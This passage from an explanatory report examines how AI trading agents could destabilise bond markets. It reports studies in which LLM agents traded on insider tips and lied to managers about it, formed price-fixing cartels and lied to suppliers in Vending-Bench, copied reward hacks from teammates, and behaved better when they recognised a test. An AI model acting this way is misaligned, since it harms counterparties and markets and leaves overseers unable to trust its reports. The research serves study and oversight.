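p₂ = 1 + b × p₁

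Without the speculators, the price does not move today and rises by £1 tomorrow. Now suppose b is 0.5 and the speculators buy until the price is up £1 today. They have paid the full value of the bond, but they still profit because the feedback traders see the rise and buy. The price goes up to £1.50 above where it started, and the speculators sell to the feedback traders at a profit of 50p a bond. The price then falls back to £1 above where it started.

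Other speculators who expect this will buy today as well, and it pays them to do so as long as tomorrow's price is higher than today's. Their competition stops when p₁ and p₂ are equal, at

1 / (1 − b)

When b is 0.5, news worth £1 moves the price by £2. The formula has the same form as the one for forced selling in the gilt crisis, because margin calls are a type of feedback trading. The reverse happens with bad news, when speculators sell first and then buy back from investors whom the fall has frightened or forced into selling.

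The model directly counters Milton Friedman's argument that speculators who buy low and sell high stabilise prices, because its speculators do this and still make the price swing more.

### Speculators that plan ahead

A basic Q-learner reacts to what its past orders earned, but it cannot work out how today's purchase will change what other investors do tomorrow. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) gives the speculators a planning module that can predict this effect. Goldstein calls the method "coupled" Q-learning. Knowledge at Wharton presented the work to a wider audience in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

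The simulated market contains feedback investors, a few informed speculators, and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against wrong prices. The speculators can profit by buying together, which starts a bubble, and then selling together to the feedback investors. They can also start a "negative bubble" by selling first and pushing the price below the asset's value. The negative bubble would matter more to a government trying to borrow.

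In the two-day example the speculators did not need to cooperate, because everyone sold on the same day. Dou gives two reasons why cooperation over many rounds is harder than in ordinary collusion. First, once a bubble is large, each speculator does best by selling before the others, so a plan that everyone liked at the start fails near the end. Second, a speculator can punish a cheat by refusing to join in the next bubble, but the cheat loses little if no large bubble was going to form anyway.

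The programs overcame both problems. Without communicating, they learned strategies built on price triggers, as the simpler programs had, but with more elaborate rules. Goldstein describes a typical path. The asset's value rises, the speculators buy until the price is well above it, and then they sell as the price comes back down. They profit from the feedback investors in both directions. Neither competing speculators nor the basic Q-learners produced this pattern.

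The behaviour appeared when feedback trading was strong. In government bond markets, the strength of feedback depends largely on leverage, so the limits on LDI funds' leverage since 2022 should leave planning speculators fewer forced sellers to exploit. Goldstein thinks that regulators who look for messages or intent before acting against collusion will miss programs that can collude without either, which is a question for the law on market manipulation.

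A related paper by the three economists, in the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) session, models bubbles that last because arbitrageurs cannot agree when to trade against them. In the simulations, AI arbitrageurs sometimes learned to coordinate and correct the price, which steadied the market. Under other conditions they destabilised it by coordinating to ride the bubble and get out in time.

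*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), by other researchers, uses a different method to prove a version of the 1990 result. Its learning agents trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula and is common on cryptocurrency exchanges. Past a certain point the agents switch from one pattern of behaviour to another, and which pattern they learn depends on where they started. The paper also finds that market makers' willingness to trade collapses at a threshold and recovers only once conditions have improved beyond it. Some dealers were similarly slow to return after Citigroup's trade in 2004.

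The same paper advises supervisors that a test for these strategies has to look at the order in which prices moved. One such test, the variance ratio, compares the variance of price changes over long and short periods. If each move is independent of the one before, the variance over ten days should be ten times the variance over one day. A higher figure means that moves tend to continue in the same direction, as they would while a bubble was forming.

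### Programs that found manipulation without being told

Years before the Wharton work, simpler experiments had shown that a program can discover market manipulation by itself. Takanobu Mizuta, a researcher at a Japanese asset manager, reported one in *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020). He used a genetic algorithm, which tries many strategies, keeps the most profitable, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. The program traded in an artificial market where its own orders moved the price. The most profitable strategy it found was market manipulation, which Mizuta had not intended.

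Mizuta's program could learn to manipulate prices only because its orders moved them in the simulated market. Many firms test a strategy by running it over recorded prices, which stay the same whatever the program does. A program trained that way cannot learn that its orders move the market or how to profit from it. Training that includes price impact gives better estimates of trading costs, but it also teaches the program which orders push prices up or down. If a developer leaves price impact out to avoid this, the program will misjudge large trades.

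David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, studied spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. A spoofer who wants to sell shares, for instance, might first enter large orders to buy them. Other traders see strong demand and raise their prices. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders before anyone fills them.

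In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd put a hand-coded spoofer into a simulated share market and trained a second program, a recogniser, to identify the spoofer's sequences of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning trader rewarded only for profit, which learned on its own to spoof because that was the best strategy available. When he added the recogniser's output to the trader's reward, the trader stopped spoofing and stayed profitable, though it earned less than it would have by spoofing.

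What a program learns also depends on the market it trained in. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023), Zhu, Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues trained some simulated traders in markets with bubbles and others in markets without them. The traders with no experience of bubbles followed short-term trends and made later bubbles bigger, while the experienced ones traded on value and tended to shrink or prevent bubbles. A bond-trading program trained on calm years resembles the inexperienced group, so the Bank of England's concern that models have seen few crises applies here.

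### Penalties in training

In its simplest form, a remedy like Byrd's replaces the usual reward with

reward = profit − c × q

where q is the recogniser's estimate of the chance that the program has just been spoofing, and c is the size of the penalty. Say that honest trading earns £60 a day with a q of zero, and obvious spoofing earns £100 with a q of 0.9. Honest trading is then the better choice if c is more than about £44.

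But the program can also learn to raise its profit after penalties by becoming harder to recognise. Suppose it finds a disguised form of spoofing that earns £90 and has a q of 0.1. A penalty of £100 reduces that to £80, so the program will still prefer disguised spoofing to honest trading. A penalty above £300 would deter it. However, honest traders also cancel most of their orders, because they have to update their prices, and no recogniser will give all of them a q of zero. If honest quoting also has a q of 0.1, a large penalty reduces its profit by the same amount, and the program may stop quoting when the market most needs quotes.

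Byrd thought that his method should work for any unwanted behaviour that a recogniser can learn to detect. Collusion is a difficult case because it can look like ordinary trading. Spoofing orders form a sequence that looks odd by itself, whereas the colluding speculator in the earlier example simply buys 25 million bonds instead of 33 million. Detecting this would require knowing how much a competing trader would have bought with the same information. The recogniser could instead look for the punishments that follow a surprising price, but a sudden burst of aggressive trading after a price move has many innocent explanations.

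A firm that adopts such a penalty gives up profit that its less careful rivals keep, so it has little reason to adopt one unless it fears a fine.

### From simulated markets to gilts

Goldstein is confident that the results apply to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but AI agents cannot tell an experiment from the real thing. This is a fair point about Q-learners, which have no concept of an experiment, but Sarah Breeden has cited evidence that some more advanced models do act differently in tests. The larger problem is that the simulated markets differ from real ones. The Wharton programs did not collude at middling levels of noise, so even in the simulation a modest change in conditions eliminated the result.

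The easiest objection to concerns about algorithmic collusion used to be that programs took too long to learn it. In a product-pricing experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), Q-learning programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on stable behaviour. That would take seven years for a program that updated once a minute for eight hours a day. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern method and found that two pricing programs can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five months at the same speed. In 36% of his simulations, the programs also learned punishments strong enough to make cheating for one round unprofitable. These programs priced products and did not trade securities. Still, the trend towards faster learning is clear, and a program that updated every second would need only a couple of days.

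Firms would be more likely to train their programs in a simulator before using them, and collusion learned there may not carry over to the market. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn tested this for product pricing in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). Programs that had learned to collude with their training partners stopped colluding when the researchers matched them with others, because each had adapted too closely to the behaviour of one rival. Programs trained separately by two banks would be in a similar position. Collusion returned when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could use, which suggests that simple programs may be better than complicated ones at colluding with unfamiliar rivals.

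Collusion is also harder to sustain with more traders. With ten informed speculators in the bond example, each would earn £2.5 million by holding back, and one that cheated would earn £7.6 million. Cheating now triples its profit instead of adding an eighth, and the others need at least four rounds of punishment to deter it instead of two. Calvano and colleagues similarly found that two programs achieved 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make, three achieved 64% and four achieved 56%. Still, four programs kept more than half of it without communicating, and *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) models a similar effect with a moderately large number of traders who supply liquidity. Parts of the gilt market, such as hedge funds' borrowing against gilts, are also quite concentrated.

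Most of these experiments use identical programs, which favours collusion because traders with the same flaws make the same mistakes. Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are foolish, as long as their errors are independent and cancel out. The review of market microstructure warns that learning agents built on similar data or the same model may share errors, which the market would then no longer average out. The similarity of real trading agents therefore matters for collusion as well as for prices.

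The simulated programs also play the same game over and over, with the same rivals and the same kind of news, for as long as they need to learn it. A gilt trader sees interest-rate policy change, competitors come and go, and the state double its borrowing. Each change makes some of a program's old estimates wrong and forces it to experiment again, and a rival may treat those experiments as cheating. New competitors can also arrive at any time. If two programs are holding back from buying a bond, a fund that knows the bond is worth £1 more than its price will buy what they left. The programs can make this less profitable by punishing the fund, but only if it stays in the market long enough to be affected.

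For government bonds, the most important omissions from the Wharton model are dealers and repo. The model's market maker always sets a price, whereas real dealers may stop quoting. Its speculators never borrow, so no lender can demand more collateral while they wait for a bubble to grow. Including both dealers and repo would make manipulation riskier. But repo is also why other investors have to sell after prices fall, and the planning speculators need those forced sales. A bond market with highly leveraged holders may therefore suit them better than the simulated one did, at least during the few weeks in a decade when many of those holders are near their limits.

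Simulations of more complex markets have produced mixed results. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which learning traders made the market more fragile although each acted sensibly, and others in which programs trained as market makers quoted prices continuously. Whether the programs cooperated or competed affected how far an order moved the price and how quickly the market recovered.

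The most relevant experiment for bonds may be Rama Cont and Wei Xiong's (2024) study of dealers. In it, competing market makers learned how wide a gap to leave between their buying and selling prices, and the gaps settled above the competitive level. Dealers' programs quote bond prices all day to the same clients and against the same few rivals, so they get the long, repetitive experience that a would-be manipulator lacks. If wider gaps cost investors an extra half-penny per £100 traded, £10 billion of daily trading would cost them £500,000 a day, though no single trade would look suspicious.

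Supervisors would find this hard to confirm. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data showing which traders use which algorithms, which is why his group turned to simulations. A wide gap between dealers' prices could result from learned collusion, but dealers also widen it when they are short of capital or nervous about the next budget.

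## Language-model agents that break rules for profit

The learning programs in the simulated markets manipulated prices without any concept of a rule. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text that includes the rules. They can explain why insider trading is illegal, and their developers train them to refuse many illegal requests. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model that can state a rule will follow it when breaking it is profitable.

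### The inside tip

In November 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, published *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. In their experiment, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, acted as a trading agent for a fictional investment firm. The firm was doing badly, the agent's manager wanted a much better quarter, and the agent had found no promising ordinary trade. Then a colleague told it about an unannounced merger. The agent had information showing that management disapproved of insider trading.

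GPT-4 bought the shares in roughly three-quarters of the runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it gave its manager a different reason for the trade, and it usually stuck to that reason when the manager asked directly. Nobody had told it to use the tip or hide it. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or added instructions against illegal acts.

In a bond market, the tip could be a client's order. If a dealer's agent learned that a pension fund was about to sell a large block of long gilts, it could profit by selling first. It would receive information like this every day.

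Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the experiment on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They varied the pressure and the instructions and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs. They then gave the same decision to teams of three agents. One agent gathered information, another recommended a trade, and the third decided and reported to the manager.

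| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Of those, misreported the reason | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, kept to the story when questioned | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The bottom row is the product of the three above it. Teams did worse almost entirely because they made the trade more often. Agents that traded on the tip nearly always hid the fact, whether or not they were part of a team. Teams may have traded more often because the tip reaches the deciding agent inside a colleague's recommendation, which may make it look approved.

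Instructions to behave ethically reduced misconduct by single agents much more than by teams. In the harshest condition, called "existential pressure", teams with ethical instructions still traded on the tip and kept up the deception in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents with the same instructions. When the instructions were ruthless, the gap was only 19 points, because single agents also misbehaved often.

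The researchers also reduced the problem by training the models on general examples of honesty, none involving trading. This cut sustained deception by teams from 62% of runs to 30%. In a second stage, each model wrote its own answers, and training moved its word choices closer to those of a smaller model already trained for honesty, which cut the figure to 15%. The models lost little general ability. The largest drop was about three percentage points, on a mathematics test.

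These seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. More recent evidence comes from tests in which a model runs a small business.

### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run in a year-long simulation. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can e-mail one another.

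Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 in early 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to BusinessDay. In the arena, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reported. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

The next few Claude models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from May, found fewer cartels and none of the earlier deception, but also lower earnings. Claude Fable 5 followed two weeks later. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one arena run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation.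 Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers pushed it to. Andon Labs speculated that the model's limits depended more on how easy an act was to detect than on how harmful it was. Misconduct did not pay in this case, since Fable 5 finished behind both of its arena rivals.

A July game between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 shows why such cartels are unstable. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

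Suppose each of the three machines sells 100 bottles a day at $2.15, for a profit of $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and every customer switches to it, it sells 300 bottles and makes $192. This lasts only until the others match its price. When Opus matched Sol's price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty.

Opus 5 learned to behave the same way. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It also identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

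The most recent detailed comparison is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not stated | Never lied |
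| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six arena games | Invented rival quotes, paid few refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Newer models are better at avoiding collusion. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times. They are not reliably more honest, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. The model with the best result never lied, so a high score does not require dishonesty. But the two better-behaved Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, earned less than the models before them. A firm that chooses its trading agent by profit alone could therefore end up with the worse-behaved version. Each model had only about six runs, so some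 of these differences in earnings may be due to luck.

The agents in these games colluded by proposing cartels in e-mails, which a supervisor could read, whereas the reinforcement-learning programs had learned to hold back without exchanging messages.

### When the money is real

AI agents have found it harder to make a profit outside simulations. In 2025, Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in its office and concluded that it would not hire the model for the job. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and try to make a real profit. The businesses on display in December 2026 had made a handful of sales at most. One that printed funeral programmes had sold two orders and lost $503.

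In trading contests, models have shown poor risk control more than rule-breaking. In the autumn of 2025, the research firm Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six models $10,000 each to trade leveraged cryptocurrency contracts. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, but four of the six lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60% of its stake. One contest is not enough to separate skill from luck, but it does show that a model able to discuss leverage sensibly can still lose most of an account in a few weeks.

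### Why a profit target leads to broken rules

The vending score is a bank balance, so a $2 refund immediately lowers it by $2, but the score does not reflect whether the customer was owed the refund. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds across six arena games. The models could write to a management mailbox, but it always sent the same noncommittal reply and management never intervened, so breaking a rule carried no penalty unless a rival or a customer reacted. Trading desks have a similar imbalance because penalties arrive long after profits.

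A language model can respond to such a target even if nobody has trained it on trading profits. Developers train models on many tasks that are graded automatically. If the grading has a flaw, exploiting it, which is called reward hacking, earns the same reward as doing the work, and the model may learn to look for flaws elsewhere. Andon Labs thinks models trained this way also learn to make excuses for what they do, which would explain why Fable 5 gave price-fixing a more respectable name.

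Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of telling agents how their work will be judged. The Harvard Business School study used programming problems and involved no trading. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade all agents to get around the test and told them to stop and report any task they could not complete. Of 68 agents working alone who were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who were not told this and had no teammates' work to look at, 4 cheated.

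### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid mainly asked whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. The November study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. The experiments were preregistered, meaning their design and planned analysis were fixed beforehand. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission accepted or rejected.

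When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents that followed a cheat wrote their own code, so they copied the idea rather than the code. Adding a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

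Vaid found signs that the record encouraged cheating both by showing agents a method that worked and by suggesting that cheating was allowed. Many agents copied rejected cheats, which could have shown them a method without suggesting that cheating was allowed. But agents were far more likely to copy cheats labelled as accepted, and in one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, that label moved internal activity part of the way towards the activity produced by explicit permission to cheat.

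Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled submissions of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating by the end. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. It did carry over to a new problem in a separate experiment within a single conversation.

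Warnings worked best when an earlier cheat had not been marked as accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

A trading firm could reproduce these conditions by giving its agents a shared log of past orders. Order limits usually check only size and price, so a modest order based on a client's confidential plans would pass. Other agents would then see in the log a profitable trade that had passed the firm's checks. No experiment has tested whether they would imitate it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would arise in normal work.

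The results also varied between models. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the same model lied to vending-machine suppliers, so a model's good conduct in one kind of task does not reliably predict its conduct in another.

### Staged scenarios

In the 2023 insider-trading test, researchers wrote the agent's earlier failures into the record and timed the tip to arrive just when the agent had run out of honest options. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer set of more than 1,500 test cases, notes that the experiment covered one task in one scenario. The 75% rate for GPT-4 therefore does not predict how often a trading agent would break the law.

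Comparisons within a staged scene are more informative. Onyame and colleagues kept the tip and the decision the same while changing the pressure, the instructions or the number of agents, so those changes probably caused the differences in behaviour. An automated judge classified the results and may have misread some runs, but its errors would have to differ greatly between teams and single agents to produce a gap of more than 30 points.

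The scene also covers a case that other tests often miss. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) observes that much research examines whether an AI system would turn against the company using it, and too little examines what it does when the company's interests conflict with the law. An agent that trades on a tip is making money for its employer, so a firm that watches only for losses and disobedience would have little reason to investigate it.

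### Models that notice the test

Unlike Goldstein's simulated traders, the newest language models can sometimes tell that they are in an experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from the benchmark's paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model suspected that suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed only small orders, and ranked twelfth.

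Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better than it would in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it used a single task. Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation.

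Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice by its Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Until developers measure that effect, a good result from a new model could mean that it follows rules more reliably or that it recognises tests more often. A firm could learn more by examining its agents' real orders and messages, because an agent is less likely to mistake real trading for a test.

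### Prompts that supply the temptation

Opus 4.6's instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. A person given that instruction might also cut corners, so some of the misconduct in the vending tests probably comes from the prompt. The insider-trading results support this, since single agents behaved much better under ethical instructions than under ruthless ones.

Even a careful prompt is not enough to prevent rule-breaking. Vaid's agents cheated although their instructions forbade it, and teams traded on the tip even when they were told to act ethically. Some users also won't write careful prompts. A customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account and tells it to make as much money as possible is giving it nearly the same instruction that Opus 4.6 received, probably without thinking of it as permission to break rules.

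## AI agents that trade alike

Economists call it herding when many traders take the same side at the same time. Herding can damage a bond market even if each sale is sensible on its own.

### Four ways to end up on the same side

Suppose a hundred AI agents hold long gilts on the morning of a bad inflation figure. Some sell because they see the price falling and assume that other sellers have information they lack. Others ignore other traders but all run on the same language model, which interprets the figure as a reason to sell. A third group runs on various models but relies on one news service, which has misreported the figure. The rest take no account of inflation and follow a rule that cuts their holdings when prices become too volatile.

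*Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) calls the first case intentional herding, because the traders infer information from what others do. The other three are unintentional. All four look the same on a trading screen, but they need different remedies. For example, a second news service would help the agents that received the wrong figure, but not those that follow the volatility rule.

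That rule is common in investment management, where it is known as a volatility target. When volatility is above the target, the agent holds

normal holding × (target volatility / current volatility)

If an agent targets volatility of 8% a year and the volatility of gilts rises from 8% to 12%, it sells a third of its gilts. The sale moves the price, which raises measured volatility and leads the agent to sell more. This spiral resembles the one in leveraged pension funds in 2022, but it can happen without a lender or a margin call, so limits on borrowing would not prevent it.

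### How correlation adds up

If 10,000 agents each buy or sell £1 million of gilts a day, independently and with either equally likely, most of their orders cancel out. The typical daily imbalance between buying and selling (its standard deviation) is £1 million times the square root of 10,000, or £100 million.

Now let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For N agents whose orders each have variance σ², the variance of the total is

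Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

| Correlation ρ | Typical imbalance | Equivalent number of independent traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 million | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | £1.0 billion | 99 |
| 0.1 | £3.2 billion | 10 |
| 0.5 | £7.1 billion | 2 |
| 1 | £10 billion | 1 |

The last column shows the number of independent traders who would produce the same imbalance if they shared the same £10 billion of orders. A correlation of 0.01 makes the imbalance ten times as large, though someone comparing two agents' records would hardly notice it. At a correlation of 0.1, the imbalance is about a quarter of average daily trading in long gilts in 2022.

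Adding more agents does not solve the problem. The variance of the average order is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

and only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call the second term a risk floor and estimated it for seven language models. They gave each model 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of its orders that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, so a large crowd of such models would vary about as much as two independent traders.

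### Do models copy the crowd?

Researchers have tested imitation more directly, with fairly reassuring results. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeats an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders act in turn. Each sees the earlier trades and gets a private hint about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. Traders state in advance what they will do after a good hint and after a bad one, which shows whether the hint affects their decision.

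Hansen and Lee gave the task to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In one version the price adjusts fully to each trade. In the other it adjusts slowly, so following the crowd can be profitable.

| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one, full adjustment | 46% | 61% |
| Bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one, slow adjustment | 51% | 97% |
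| Made the same trade whatever the hint, full adjustment | 19% | 9% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint, slow adjustment | 12% | 0% |

Even the models in the 9% were trading against the crowd, but they avoided herding partly by mistake. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.52 because it valued a 30% chance of 100 at 30. This calculation left out the fact that the price had fallen that far because earlier traders had sold, probably on bad hints of their own. With slow adjustment, following the crowd would have been the better choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never did.

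A trading firm would want to correct that mistake. After Hansen and Lee told the models when following the crowd was worthwhile, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in the slow version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Tuning an agent for profit could therefore bring back some of the herding that the untuned models avoided.

The experiment also gave each trader its own hint, whereas real agents often read the same news. If the asset is worth 100, each hint has a 30% chance of being wrong, so eight independent hints will all be wrong about once in 15,000 cases. If all eight agents share one hint and follow it, they will all sell 30% of the time. Hansen and Lee deliberately excluded this kind of herding and the effects of shared models.

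In one side experiment, the researchers changed the colours of the hints given to the models, from white for good and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. A quarter of the models' decisions were then the wrong way round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, so a market full of agents built on it would have traded in the wrong direction together. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

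Other experiments have found more imitation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, contrasts the Federal Reserve result with Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. The survey found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, so nobody knows which behaviour is more common in real markets.

### Simulated markets of language models

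In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulated a share market with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The share's true value was $28, its expected dividend of $1.40 divided by an interest rate of 5%. When trading began at $14, eight agents brought the price up towards $28 within 15 rounds. When trading began at $56, the price stayed far above $28. If bond-trading agents behaved this way, they would buy after an excessive fall, which would help a government that needed to borrow. But two of the eight agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, which may explain much of the difference.

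In a later version, Lopez-Lira let the agents post messages and used two influencers, four followers, two value investors and one contrarian. The influencers called the share cheap at $28, the followers repeated it, and the price reached $30.80. The influencers then called it expensive and the price fell back. The followers ignored the contrarian's warning, while the value investors sold near the top. Four of the nine agents were designed to be open to social influence, so the run shows how such followers can move a price, but not how many real agents would act like them.

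Without such roles, models often trade more sensibly than people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices stayed close to true value and bubbles were weaker than in the same experiments with human traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models' trades follow their stated expectations more closely than human investors' trades do. This makes a single agent more consistent, but when many agents have the same expectation, they also trade without the hesitation that would have spread out their orders.

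Ross and colleagues simulated a market for 100 rounds, in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced traders who placed random orders with agents running on one of three models. The more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. The agents all traded in the same direction, towards the true value. Correlated trading is dangerous when the agents share an error or when they all have to sell regardless of price.

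Models also seem to trade more alike as they improve. Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, those with higher scores on general tests agreed more in the part of their trading that the price gap did not explain. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, the pairs reuse the same seven models, so the sample is effectively smaller than 21, and a modest effect of sharing a developer could easily have gone undetected.

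### When risk rules do the selling

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, independent researcher Kohli (2026) tried to separate the effects of shared opinions from those of shared rules. Kohli simulated a market of 20 American shares in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. The agents take their views from a few language models, and automatic checks cut a client's holdings when volatility or losses pass a limit. The simulation uses share returns from 1990 to 2022 and assumes that one provider has 80.5% of users, its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

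On these assumptions, the agents' views vary like those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve. But the worst market-wide falls came from the agents' risk checks, which moved money out of the market. Shared views mostly moved money within the market, because an agent that dislikes one share usually buys another. The worst five-day falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the agents as with an older type of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points.

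These figures come from one model with many assumptions, and it covered shares rather than government bonds. An agent responding to a bad budget has little reason to swap one long gilt for another, because the same news lowers the price of both. Shared opinions may therefore cause more market-wide selling in gilts than they did in Kohli's model.

### The Agentic Financial Market Model

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) proposes a more general model, the Agentic Financial Market Model. It describes each agent by five features: how far it can act without approval, how much its models and data differ from those of other agents, how closely it follows common signals, how much it depends on shared suppliers, and how well supervisors can see and control it. In the model, the average correlation between agents' trades rises as they follow common signals more closely and depend more on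 shared suppliers, and falls as their models and data become more diverse.

Gong distinguishes what an agent recommends from what it trades. Two banks' agents may recommend the same sale at nine in the morning, but if one bank takes until the afternoon to approve it, the market has time to absorb the first sale before the second arrives. Greater autonomy removes that delay, which can make prices respond faster to news on an ordinary day but worsen a rush to sell in a crisis. Gong expects systemic risk to rise disproportionately when autonomy and dependence on shared suppliers grow faster than supervision.

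The stylised model predicts the direction of each feature's effect on the market but not its size, and Gong says it is not calibrated. The paper's empirical part examines how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents, so it does not test the model's predictions about stability. The model is mainly useful as a guide to what supervisors should measure.

### Project Logos

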